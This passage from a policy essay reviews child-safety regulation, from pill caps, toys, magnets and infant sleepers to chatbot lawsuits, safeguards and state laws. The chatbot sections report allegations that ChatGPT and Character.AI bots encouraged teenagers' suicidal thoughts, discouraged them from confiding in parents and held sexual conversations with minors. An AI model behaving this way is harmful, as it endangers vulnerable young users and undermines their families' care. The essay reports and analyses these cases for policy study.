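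Viscusi's best evidence for lulling is the increase in poisonings from products without safety caps. But acetaminophen was becoming more popular in the 1970s, and more bottles in more homes would lead to more accidents even if parents were as careful as before. Total deaths fell from 135 in 1974 to 64 in 1984, whereas they should have risen or declined more slowly if lulling had canceled out the benefit of the caps. This is only a rough check, because deaths might have fallen even faster without lulling.

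Rodgers's account therefore fits the evidence on deaths better, and his data cover more years. Viscusi was probably right that some parents left the caps off, and the 1995 change to the adult test was a sensible response. Regulators also extended the requirement to acetaminophen and ibuprofen, so parents who had become less careful about aspirin no longer had those painkillers at home without safety caps.

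### The increase in opioid deaths

Poisoning deaths among young children rose from 17 in 2018 to 97 in 2022, the most since the 1970s, then fell to 90 in 2023. Narcotics and hallucinogens, a category that includes opioids, accounted for most of the increase, rising from 10 deaths in 2018 to 66 in 2023.

Feldman (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman*, criticized the CPSC's staff for not naming a cause and said it was likely fentanyl, an extremely strong synthetic opioid. That is plausible, but the published categories do not separate fentanyl from other narcotics. The problem also began before the recent spike. The opioid death rate among children under five more than tripled between 1999 and 2016, according to *Trends in opioid-, alcohol-, and drug-related mortality among US children*. Changes in the drug supply and better reporting may both have contributed to the later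 increase.

Prescription opioids must come in child-resistant packaging, but a dealer's bag of pills or powder isn't child-resistant. Babies under one died from opioids at a higher rate in 2023 than children aged one to four, and few babies could have opened a bottle. This suggests that many of the children found drugs that were already out of a package. Qin points out that it would take a study of the death certificates to find out how many deaths better packaging could have prevented.

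Deaths outside the narcotics category also rose, from 7 in 2018 to 24 in 2023. These numbers are small and vary a lot from year to year, but opioids may not explain the whole increase.

### Why the rule worked

The packaging rule was hard to evade because it came with a test that different testers could repeat. If a company calls an ordinary cap child-resistant, testers can disprove the claim by giving the package to a group of four-year-olds and counting how many open it. Television stations could call *The Jetsons* educational because the FCC had no clear way to show that it wasn't. A similar test for chatbots would need a definition of failure as clear as a child opening the package.

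The remedy was also cheap. A pharmacist writing in U.S. Pharmacist recalls that the pharmacy once stocked both safety caps and ordinary ones. It later put safety caps on every prescription unless the patient asked for something else, partly to avoid the cost of stocking both.

The history of the flow restrictor shows that low cost does not ensure companies will adopt a safety device when the law doesn't require it. This small plastic part fits into the neck of a bottle and slows the liquid, so a child who gets the cap off can drink only a little at a time. According to Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids*, it costs pennies, and drug makers agreed in 2011 to add it to infants' and children's acetaminophen. They did, but most other liquid medicines still lacked the device when ProPublica investigated, because companies worried about the cost and regulators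 did not act. Federal rules do limit the flow of certain furniture polishes to 2 milliliters per squeeze.

### What the caps cannot prevent

Under the rule, a package can pass even if one in five children opens it within ten minutes, and a child at home may have much longer. In 1981 CPSC was still telling parents, in *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons*, to close every container properly and store it out of reach.

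Some packages do not have to be child-resistant, so that elderly and disabled people can get at their medicine. A company may sell one size of a product in an ordinary package if it also supplies child-resistant ones. The ordinary package must carry the words "This Package for Households Without Young Children." Patients can also ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap. These exceptions are reasonable for someone with arthritis who lives alone, but they leave an easily opened bottle in the house when grandchildren visit.

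People also move pills into weekly organizers, purses and plastic bags. Healthcare Packaging's *Packaging's role in poison prevention* reports that the chair of the Poison Prevention Week Council warned about medicines that people repackage at home in containers without child-resistant closures. By then the company has met its legal duty, and the child's safety depends on the adult again.

Finally, the rule protects children only from products on the list. Congress had to pass a separate law, which took effect in 2016, to cover the liquid nicotine in electronic cigarettes. Medicines could also become exempt when companies began selling them without a prescription, because the general requirement covered only prescription drugs. The CPSC closed that gap only for drugs whose makers applied to sell them over the counter on or after January 29, 2002.

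## Safety standards for toys, nursery products and magnets

Under the packaging rules, a cap passes only if most children in a test panel can't open it. Until 2008, American law was much less strict about most toys and nursery products. It banned some hazards, such as lead paint and small parts in toys for children under three, but companies could usually check their own products and helped write many of the standards.

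The CPSC, which enforces the packaging rules, is responsible for thousands of types of products. It can set performance requirements, require warnings or instructions, and pursue recalls (CPSC Office of Inspector General, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2026). But Congress has limited how the agency may use these powers.

### Voluntary standards, recalls and secrecy

Most American standards for children's products come from ASTM International, a private organization whose committees include manufacturers, engineers and consumer advocates. Compliance is voluntary unless a law requires it. Since 1981 the CPSC has generally had to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow it. To issue a rule, the agency must also find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs. A good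 voluntary standard can protect children without years of rulemaking, but manufacturers get a large say in how safe their products have to be.

If a product hurts children despite safety standards, the main remedy is a recall. A company must tell the CPSC when it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the two usually negotiate what the company will do about it. Recalls work well for stock still in warehouses but badly for products already in people's homes. In 2017 the CPSC put the correction rate for recalled products in consumers' hands at about 6%.

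Parents may also learn of a danger late because of section 6(b) of the CPSC's main statute. Before the agency names a brand of cradle in which babies have reportedly died, it must normally send the manufacturer the information it plans to release, allow time for comments, and take reasonable steps to ensure that the disclosure is accurate and fair. The notice period was 30 days until 2008 and has been 15 since, though the agency can shorten it to protect public health. Stricter limits apply to the hazard reports that companies file about their own products.

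The law protects companies from false accusations, which could ruin a small firm before anyone corrected them. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1997) examined whether there was evidence that the agency had broken the rules on releasing information about manufacturers. But under these rules, a company can know about deaths for months while parents keep using the product. The federal car safety agency, by contrast, publishes drivers' complaints by make and model.

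### The 2007 recalls and the 2008 act

In 2006 a four-year-old boy died of lead poisoning after swallowing a charm sold with a pair of sneakers, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* (2020). In June 2007 RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden railway toys because of lead paint, and Mattel recalled several large batches of toys that summer. Both companies' recalled toys were made in China. Lead paint on toys had been illegal in the United States since 1978, so Congress needed a way to find violations before toys reached children more than it needed a new ban.

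The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* attributes the resulting law to public alarm over the recalls and to doubts about whether the CPSC was effective. Only four members of Congress voted against the final bill. For products designed mainly for children 12 and under, the 2008 act made these changes:

- It cut the lead limit for paint from 600 parts per million to 90. It also set a limit for the other parts a child can touch, which fell in stages from 600 to 100 by August 2011.
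- A manufacturer or importer must have samples tested by a laboratory that the CPSC has accepted, then certify that the product meets the rules.
- The product must carry a permanent tracking label that identifies who made it, where and when, so that a company can recall one bad batch.
- ASTM's toy standard became mandatory.
- The CPSC had to write mandatory standards for cribs, strollers, walkers and other durable nursery products, at least as strict as the voluntary ones.

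The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, much as app developers choose and pay the safe harbor programs under COPPA. The conflict of interest is less serious with toys because a second laboratory can test the same toy for lead and expose a false result. In 2009 the CPSC even accepted some of Mattel's own laboratories, provided the company protected them from pressure by its managers.

### Small makers and the 2011 relief

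The cost of testing depends more on the number of designs than on the number of toys. If a test costs $1,000, a company that sells a million identical trucks pays a tenth of a cent per truck, while a woodworker who makes 50 pays $20 per truck. Small toymakers, who had no part in the 2007 scandal, thought the law would put them out of business while Mattel hardly noticed the expense.

Others objected that the lead limits covered too many products. Libraries worried about old children's books, thrift shops about used clothes and toys, and motorbike dealers about children's models, whose metal parts often contained some lead that children were unlikely to swallow. The CPSC postponed enforcing many of the testing requirements while it worked out exceptions.

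In August 2011 Congress passed a second law, which exempted ordinary books from the testing requirement and most used children's products from the lead limit for materials. The final reduction to 100 parts per million applied only to newly made products. The law also created a category of small-batch manufacturers, with no more than $1 million in annual sales of consumer products and no more than 7,500 units of the product in question. They can avoid third-party testing for some requirements, but not those for lead paint, small parts, cribs, pacifiers or children's metal jewelry. They must still meet the underlying limits.

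The 2011 law is a sensible model for exempting small companies because it relaxed the proof required of them but kept full testing for the worst hazards. Britain, by comparison, exempts small food companies from the advertising restrictions altogether.

The CPSC counted 172 toy recalls in fiscal year 2008, 19 of them for lead, and 38 in 2012, 3 of them for lead. The drop probably reflects some real improvement, but companies and officials were looking unusually hard for lead in 2008. Recall counts also don't measure children's health. Children's blood lead levels had been falling for decades, mainly because lead was removed from gasoline and house paint, so any effect from changes in toys would be hard to detect.

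### Baby walkers: a voluntary standard that worked

A baby walker is a seat on a wheeled frame that lets a baby who cannot yet walk move around a room. A baby in a walker can also roll down a staircase. In 1992, American emergency rooms treated an estimated 25,700 children under 15 months for walker injuries, according to the CPSC, and advocacy groups asked the agency to ban walkers.

In 1994 the CPSC began work on a mandatory rule for baby walkers. In the agency's *Safety Commission Votes To Begin Rulemaking On Baby Walkers*, its chairman, Ann Brown, said it could drop the rulemaking if the industry developed an adequate standard for falls down stairs. ASTM published one in 1997, and the agency ended the rulemaking in 2002 because, given the new standard, it could not make the findings the law required for a rule.

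CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Walkers* (2009) describes the main test. A tester seats an infant-sized dummy in the walker on a hardwood platform. A rope attached to a falling eight-pound weight pulls the walker toward the edge, and the walker passes if it does not fall off. Many manufacturers met the test by adding rubber strips to the underside, which grip the floor when a wheel drops over a step.

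The most useful figures come from Sims and colleagues (2018), in *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States*, who used records from a national sample of emergency rooms. The Hospitalist reports their estimates:

| Period | Walker injuries per year, children under 15 months |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 20,650 |
| 2003 | 3,201 |
| 2006–2009 (average) | 2,801 |
| 2010–2014 (average) | 2,165 |

Baby walker injuries fell by 85% between 1990 and 2003, before any mandatory rule on stair falls. But families were also buying fewer walkers. Annual sales dropped from a peak of nearly 2 million in the early 1990s to about 600,000 in 2005, and the CPSC estimates that the number in use fell by 55% between 1996 and 2005. Many parents had heard about the danger, and companies had begun selling stationary activity centers, in which a baby can bounce and play.

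The CPSC estimated 24,000 baby walker injuries in 1994. A 55% drop in the number of walkers would by itself have reduced that to about 10,800 in 2005. The actual estimate was 2,600, so injuries per walker also fell by around three-quarters. This calculation is rough because the years do not match exactly, and parents may also have become more careful with the walkers they still had.

Changes in how children were injured also suggest that the new design mattered. Falls down stairs made up more than 80% of walker injuries from 1990 to 1996, 66% from 1997 to 2009, and 41% from 2010 to 2014. A drop in walker ownership alone would have reduced all kinds of walker injury at a similar rate. The most likely reason for the shift is that walkers had become better at stopping at the top step, though stair gates could also explain part of it.

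The mandatory rule of 2010 made the test harder to pass by luck. The 1997 version assumed that a walker weighed eight pounds, but the newer models that CPSC staff weighed were 11 to 14 pounds. The new rule used the walker's actual weight, specified the test equipment and added a parking-brake test, as CPSC (2010) announced. It also applied to every company supplying the American market, whereas staff believed that three of the seven or more suppliers were not following the voluntary standard.

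Average injuries after the rule were 23% lower than in the four years before. The CPSC had found no significant trend from 2004 to 2008, so the drop probably didn't just continue an earlier decline. But unsafe older walkers were wearing out during those years, which would have reduced injuries even without a new rule.

Walkers that pass the test can still carry a baby to a hot stove or a swimming pool. Three of the eight deaths reported to the CPSC from 2004 to 2008 were drownings, and at least two of those involved walkers certified to the voluntary standard. The American Academy of Pediatrics has called for a ban since 2001, and Canada banned walkers in 2004. The standard reduced falls down stairs, which made an American ban less urgent.

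### Magnets: a ban, a gap and another ban

Small rare-earth magnets are much stronger than ordinary ones. If a child swallows two of them, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and trap the tissue until a hole forms. *The Ingestion of 62 Magnetic Beads by a Two-Year-Old Child* reports that 75% of 20 complicated cases from 2003 to 2006 involved a perforated bowel.

The toy standard that became mandatory under the 2008 act kept loose, powerful magnets out of toys for children under 14. Sellers of magnet sets, such as Buckyballs, then marketed them to adults as desk toys. A set might contain more than 200 small balls, and an adult who lost two was unlikely to notice. Toddlers could still pick up the magnets despite the adult label, much as younger children still get onto websites with a minimum age of 13.

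In 2012 the CPSC persuaded most American sellers to withdraw their magnet sets and sued the maker of Buckyballs, which soon went out of business. In 2014 the CPSC issued a rule, effective April 2015, that banned strong magnets from such sets.

In November 2016 a federal appeals court vacated the rule after Zen Magnets, one of the remaining sellers, challenged it. The court held that the CPSC had not adequately explained its estimate of injuries, many of which only possibly involved magnet sets, or adequately weighed the magnets' usefulness in education and research. When it estimated the rule's benefits, the agency had also not properly accounted for the drop in injuries since the withdrawals began. Sales resumed, and in September 2022 the CPSC issued a new rule that limits the strength of loose magnets small enough to swallow in products sold for entertainment, jewelry or stress relief.

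Because the magnets left the market, came back and then faced a second ban, researchers could see whether injuries followed sales. These are the main findings:

- Emergency room records suggest 16,386 possible magnet ingestions by American children from 2002 to 2011, or about 1,600 a year, as *The clinical and economic burden of rare‐earth magnet ingestion in children* reports.
- Cases peaked at more than 3,000 in 2012, then fell by 13% a year until 2015, according to *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*. That amounts to a fall of about a third over three years.
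- Leah Middelberg and colleagues counted cases reported to poison centers. The yearly average was 33% lower in 2012–2017 than in 2008–2011, then rose by 444% in 2018–2019.
- One large children's hospital saw more cases in 2017–2020, after the rule had gone, according to *Esophagogastric Fistula*.

The pattern is persuasive because cases fell in two kinds of national data after the withdrawals, and cases rose again after sales resumed. A gradual change in how parents supervise children would not easily produce a fall and then such a sharp rise. Most of the measured fall came before the rule took effect, so it was largely due to the withdrawals and the lawsuit.

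The size of the effect is much less certain. There was no comparison group for the country, and doctors often do not record in emergency room notes whether a child swallowed a desk toy, a refrigerator magnet or a piece of a building set. News coverage may have led more parents to call a poison center. The hospital figures come from a single place, where doctors may have become more likely to look for magnets and which may have received more referrals from elsewhere. Cheap magnets were also becoming easier to buy online, so cases might have risen somewhat after 2016 even with the rule. Comparing these cases with those of children who swallowed coins over the same years would help, since better reporting should affect both.

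### Inclined sleepers

In 2009, Mattel's Fisher-Price brand introduced the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, a padded cradle that held a baby at an angle of about 30 degrees. Pediatricians advise putting babies to sleep on a flat, firm surface. On a slope, a baby's head can fall forward and block the airway, and a baby who rolls over may be unable to get free of the padding.

The 2008 act had required the CPSC to write a mandatory standard for bassinets, and a strict one could have excluded such a steep product. Instead, an ASTM committee that included Fisher-Price employees wrote a separate standard for inclined sleepers. The 2015 version allowed a slope of up to 30 degrees, and in 2017 the CPSC proposed to make a version of it mandatory. A company could therefore meet the standard with a product that contradicted medical advice. Unlike the walker committee, which had designed its test to prevent a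 known cause of injury, the sleeper committee accepted the slope that made the product dangerous.

Secrecy then delayed the warning. In May 2018 the CPSC said that babies had died in inclined sleepers but did not name a brand. Events moved quickly once the names came out:

1. On April 5, 2019, the CPSC and Fisher-Price warned parents to stop using the Rock 'n Play once a baby was three months old or could roll over. They cited ten deaths since 2015.
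2. On April 8, the magazine Consumer Reports linked the product to at least 32 deaths. It had received data from the CPSC that identified the manufacturers, which the agency had released by mistake.
3. On April 12, Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

The CPSC then hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, to test inclined sleepers with babies. Mannen concluded that none of the products she tested was safe for infant sleep. Fisher-Price could have commissioned a similar study before it sold the first inclined sleeper.

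By January 2023 the CPSC knew of about 100 deaths in the Rock 'n Play, at least eight of them after the recall. Some babies die in their sleep on any surface, so the sleeper may not have caused all of these deaths. But Mannen's results and the reports of babies who had rolled over make it very likely that it caused many. The deaths after the recall show the danger of relying on parents to hear about a recall and give up a product that helps their baby sleep.

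Congress passed the Safe Sleep for Babies Act in May 2022. Since that November, the Act has banned the sale of sleepers that slope by more than 10 degrees and are meant for babies under one. The ban came 13 years after such sleepers were introduced, although a slope limit would have been easy to write and to check with a protractor.

### The commission in 2025 and 2026

The CPSC is now smaller, and the president has more control over it. It had about 545 employees in 2024, while its 2026 budget request covered 459, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. The 2027 request is again for 459 staff and $135 million, 10% less money than in 2025. The administration also wants to move the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services (Consumer Federation of America, 2026), which would take an act of Congress.

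By law the Consumer Product Safety Commission has five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. In May 2025 President Trump fired the three Democrats without giving a cause. A district court reinstated them in June, but in July the Supreme Court let the president remove them again while the case continued. The two remaining Republicans voted to give almost all the commission's powers to one of them, the acting chairman Peter Feldman. The other resigned in August, and Feldman ran the agency alone for about a year. The commission normally needs three members to act, and when Mondaq published its account, no court had ruled on whether the transfer of powers was legal.

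The CPSC announced that two new commissioners restored its quorum on September 8, 2026. Two weeks later, an appeals court upheld the firings of CPSC commissioners (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026). A judge closed the case on November 30, citing that decision and a June Supreme Court ruling that allowed the president to fire FTC members at will (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026). The priorities of the CPSC and FTC may now change more sharply with each president.

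Opinions differ on how well the CPSC still works. Two former commissioners told CBS News, in *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*, that the cuts are hurting consumers. The mother in the title, Trista Hamsmith, wants a toy rule that has stalled. Her daughter died after swallowing a button battery from a remote control. The agency's inspector general, however, has praised its current leaders for improving management and accountability. The CPSC had also issued 376 recalls and safety warnings by September 18, 2025, more than in all of 2024, its previous record year. A high count shows the agency is active, but it may also mean that more dangerous products are reaching homes.

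### Products shipped directly from abroad

The Consumer Federation of America's *Online Marketplaces Are Fueling an American Product Safety Crisis* (2025) favors the second explanation. The 2008 act works best when an American company imports a container of toys, because that company has to certify them and the CPSC can fine it. A parent who orders magnets from an overseas seller may receive them directly, with no American importer for the agency to hold responsible. If the seller ignores a recall request, the CPSC can publish a warning but may have no practical way to make the seller refund buyers. The agency has issued many such warnings about magnet sets that broke the 2022 rule, including sets sold through Amazon, Walmart's website and Temu.

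Regulators can instead hold responsible the companies that connect these sellers with parents. In July 2024 the CPSC ruled that Amazon is a distributor of products that other companies sell on its site but Amazon stores and ships. That makes Amazon responsible for recalls of those products, which in this case included children's sleepwear that failed flammability rules. Amazon, which calls itself a logistics provider for such sales, sued in 2025 to overturn the ruling. The ruling does not cover products that a seller ships directly to the buyer.

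The CPSC is also trying to stop illegal products at the border. A January 2025 rule requires importers to file safety certificates electronically, even for small parcels, and set July 2026 as the start date for most imports. The agency has a new analytic center to help target illegal shipments, according to its October 2026 announcement. Electronic certificates should make missing paperwork easier to spot, but a dishonest seller can file a false one, so inspectors will still have to open some parcels and test the contents.

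## Chatbots: lawsuits, new laws and what companies changed

Unlike cribs, chatbots did not have to pass a safety test before reaching children, so most of the legal pressure and most of the safeguards came after release.

| Date | Allegation or legal step | Company change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection regulator blocks Replika | Replika removes erotic role-play |
| March–April 2023 | The same regulator blocks ChatGPT | OpenAI asks Italian users to declare their age |
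| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google over her son's death | Character.AI announces crisis messages and changes to its models for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | The FTC sends information orders to seven companies | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
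| October 2025 | California enacts its first chatbot law, SB 243 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Garcia settles | OpenAI begins predicting users' ages |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | – |
| August 2026 | A Senate committee approves rules for chatbots | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| September 2026 | California enacts SB 1119, known as Adam's Law | – |
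| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI; New York enacts a stricter law | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, lets people talk to an invented friend or partner. In February 2023 the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. New users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block people who said they were children.

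Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika that month. The order may not have been the only reason, because users had also complained about unwanted sexual messages. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and found that the age checks the company had added since the order were still deficient.

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, partly because OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but never checked users' ages. The service returned on April 28 with a screen where users in Italy had to declare that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The threat of losing a whole country led OpenAI to add this step within a month, but self-declaration is the weakest form of age assurance. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations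 that included the lack of age verification. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters, most of them created by other users. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had already rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

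Character.AI announced safeguards as the suit became public, including a message that directs users to a suicide hotline. Two Texas families sued in December 2024, and within days the company announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. In March 2025 it added weekly activity emails for parents, which parents receive only if their teenager invites them.

These steps did not make the app safe. In September 2025 the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation on accounts registered to children. The testers were adults, and the groups defined harm broadly, but the count included sexual conversations that the model for teenagers should have prevented.

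On October 29, 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. To enforce the ban, the company combined its own age estimates with checks by an outside firm. Little public evidence exists about how many minors still got past these checks.

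Garcia's case never reached trial. A filing on January 7, 2026, showed that she had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the terms or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

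Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It had also struggled to earn revenue, so the bankruptcy does not show that protecting children ruined the company.

### OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On August 26 his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The same day, OpenAI promised parental controls and admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

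OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on September 29. A parent who links their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, change some settings and receive an alert in certain high-risk situations. Like the V-chip, the controls have no effect unless a family sets them up.

Age prediction requires no action from parents. OpenAI announced it in September 2025, saying it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and began using it in January 2026. A machine learning model estimates a user's age from the age of the account, hours of activity, conversation topics and the age they gave. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company wanted to allow verified adults more, including erotica, and it could do that more safely if it knew who was a child.

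OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced the largest change on August 18, 2026. Users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a version with stronger limits on conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance. This version consists of settings, instructions and filters around ChatGPT rather than a new model. Teenagers cannot turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026), an OpenAI vice president says the company wants to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them or exposing them to unsuitable material.

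### Testing the teen version

The Youth AI Safety Institute, a laboratory run by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch, using the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

- **Sexual content.** ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised.
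- **Crisis referrals.** It missed more than one in four of the referrals that the testers thought a conversation warranted.
- **Parental alerts.** On more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating produced no alert.
- **Age prediction.** Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

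*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and discussed hurting herself for 15 minutes. Other conversations lasted up to an hour, and no parent received a warning.

The alerts did work on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, so the system may rely on a user's history. If so, the tests on new accounts understate how well the alerts work for a teenager who has confided in ChatGPT for months. But that would not help a teenager in a first crisis. OpenAI also has to keep false alarms rare enough that parents don't ignore the alerts, and the tests did not measure how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause.

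The institute gets some of its money from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, and its parent organization campaigns for stricter laws. Its before-and-after comparisons are still much better evidence than a company's announcement. The result on age may also matter in court, because many laws protect a minor once the company has reason to know the user's age. A company would find that hard to deny when its own chatbot has acknowledged that the user is 13.

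### The states sue OpenAI

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

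The states rely on consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while it coached people to kill themselves, gave dangerous medical advice and, according to Arizona, sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, as Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports. A group of privacy experts and former officials had recommended using existing law this way in EPIC's guide for enforcers, *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025).

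OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that the rules should apply to every AI company. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states say the new version may be no less dangerous. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents in 2025 without deciding whether its product is safe now.

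Similar suits led Meta to agree in August 2026 to stronger safeguards on Facebook and Instagram, as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Private suits are also spreading to other chatbots. In November a suit accused Google of letting its Gemini chatbot help a 13-year-old girl plan how to kill herself, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

### Which pressure explains the timing

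The timing of the companies' announcements best fits a response to lawsuits over individual children and the publicity around them. Character.AI announced changes as Garcia's suit became public and again within days of the Texas suit, and OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued. California's SB 243 cannot explain those promises, because the governor signed it later and it did not require parental controls.

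The effect of a lawsuit is much harder to separate from the effect of the news coverage it causes. Meta's experience suggests that publicity alone can lead a company to change its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Two weeks later Meta said it was training the chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers.

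The changes companies made in September and October 2025 have too many possible causes to attribute to any one of them. On September 11, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from engagement. The FTC can demand such information without accusing a company of breaking the law. On September 16, OpenAI announced age prediction, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate the same day.

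Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors a year after Garcia sued, so her lawsuit alone does not explain the timing. By then the company faced other lawsuits and questions from the FTC. California had just enacted SB 243, and the day before Character.AI announced the change, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company may also have wanted to settle the lawsuits, which it did ten weeks later.

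It is similarly unclear what prompted ChatGPT for Teens. It launched about two months after Florida's suit and 13 days after a Senate committee's vote, but also just before the new school year. Internal emails and product plans could show what persuaded the companies and when. A trial in the Garcia case might have made such documents public, but the case settled.

### The twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then, and the other nine start in 2027, so nobody can yet say whether they protect children.

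| Mechanism | States | Strictest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | All 12 | Washington: the chatbot may not claim to be human to any user |
| Detect suicidal messages and refer the user to help | All 12 | Oregon: further intervention, based on clinical practice, if the messages continue |
| Limit sexual content and manipulative features for minors | 10 | Connecticut: no companion chatbot for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
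| Estimate users' ages | 2 | Colorado: a general duty to use commercially reasonable methods |

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she wants to hurt herself. The app must already have told her that it is AI, and it must now recognize the message and direct her to a crisis service. In states that also limit manipulative features, the chatbot must not discourage her from telling her mother or offer her points to keep talking. Most of those states apply these limits only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that she is a minor.

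Disclosure is the easiest duty to check and probably the least useful in this case. When Sewell Setzer used Character.AI, it already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. A teenager can know that a chatbot is software and still become attached to it. A crisis protocol addresses the danger more directly, but a company can publish a protocol that often fails, so the tests of ChatGPT's referrals matter.

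Several states also forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals. Colorado extends the ban to other licensed professions, including lawyers and dietitians.

### Connecticut's "capable of" test

Most of the laws require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies. Connecticut instead forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Its list of these interactions is longer than other states' lists and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

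The difference could be large. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of 100,000, and 50,000 teenagers each have 20 conversations a month, their million conversations will include about ten harmful replies. The company might persuade a judge in another state that its measures were reasonable. In Connecticut it would have to argue that nobody could foresee those ten replies, although its own tests may have predicted them.

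Taken literally, the test could bar nearly every general-purpose chatbot that meets the definition, because determined users can get almost any model to produce harmful output. A court might avoid this by reading "reasonably foreseeable" to cover only harms likely in ordinary use. Until a court does so, a cautious company may exclude minors in Connecticut.

### California's SB 243 and Adam's Law

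SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any chatbot capable of acting as a companion, whether or not the company sells it as one, so it probably reaches some general-purpose chatbots. The law requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and maintain a protocol for suicidal users. For users they know to be minors, companies must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

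Adam's Law, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, replaces the rules for known minors. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company therefore gains nothing by not asking users their age, unlike a general-audience website under COPPA.

For an app, the phone does much of the work:

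1. When someone sets up a device, another California law requires the operating system to ask for the user's age.
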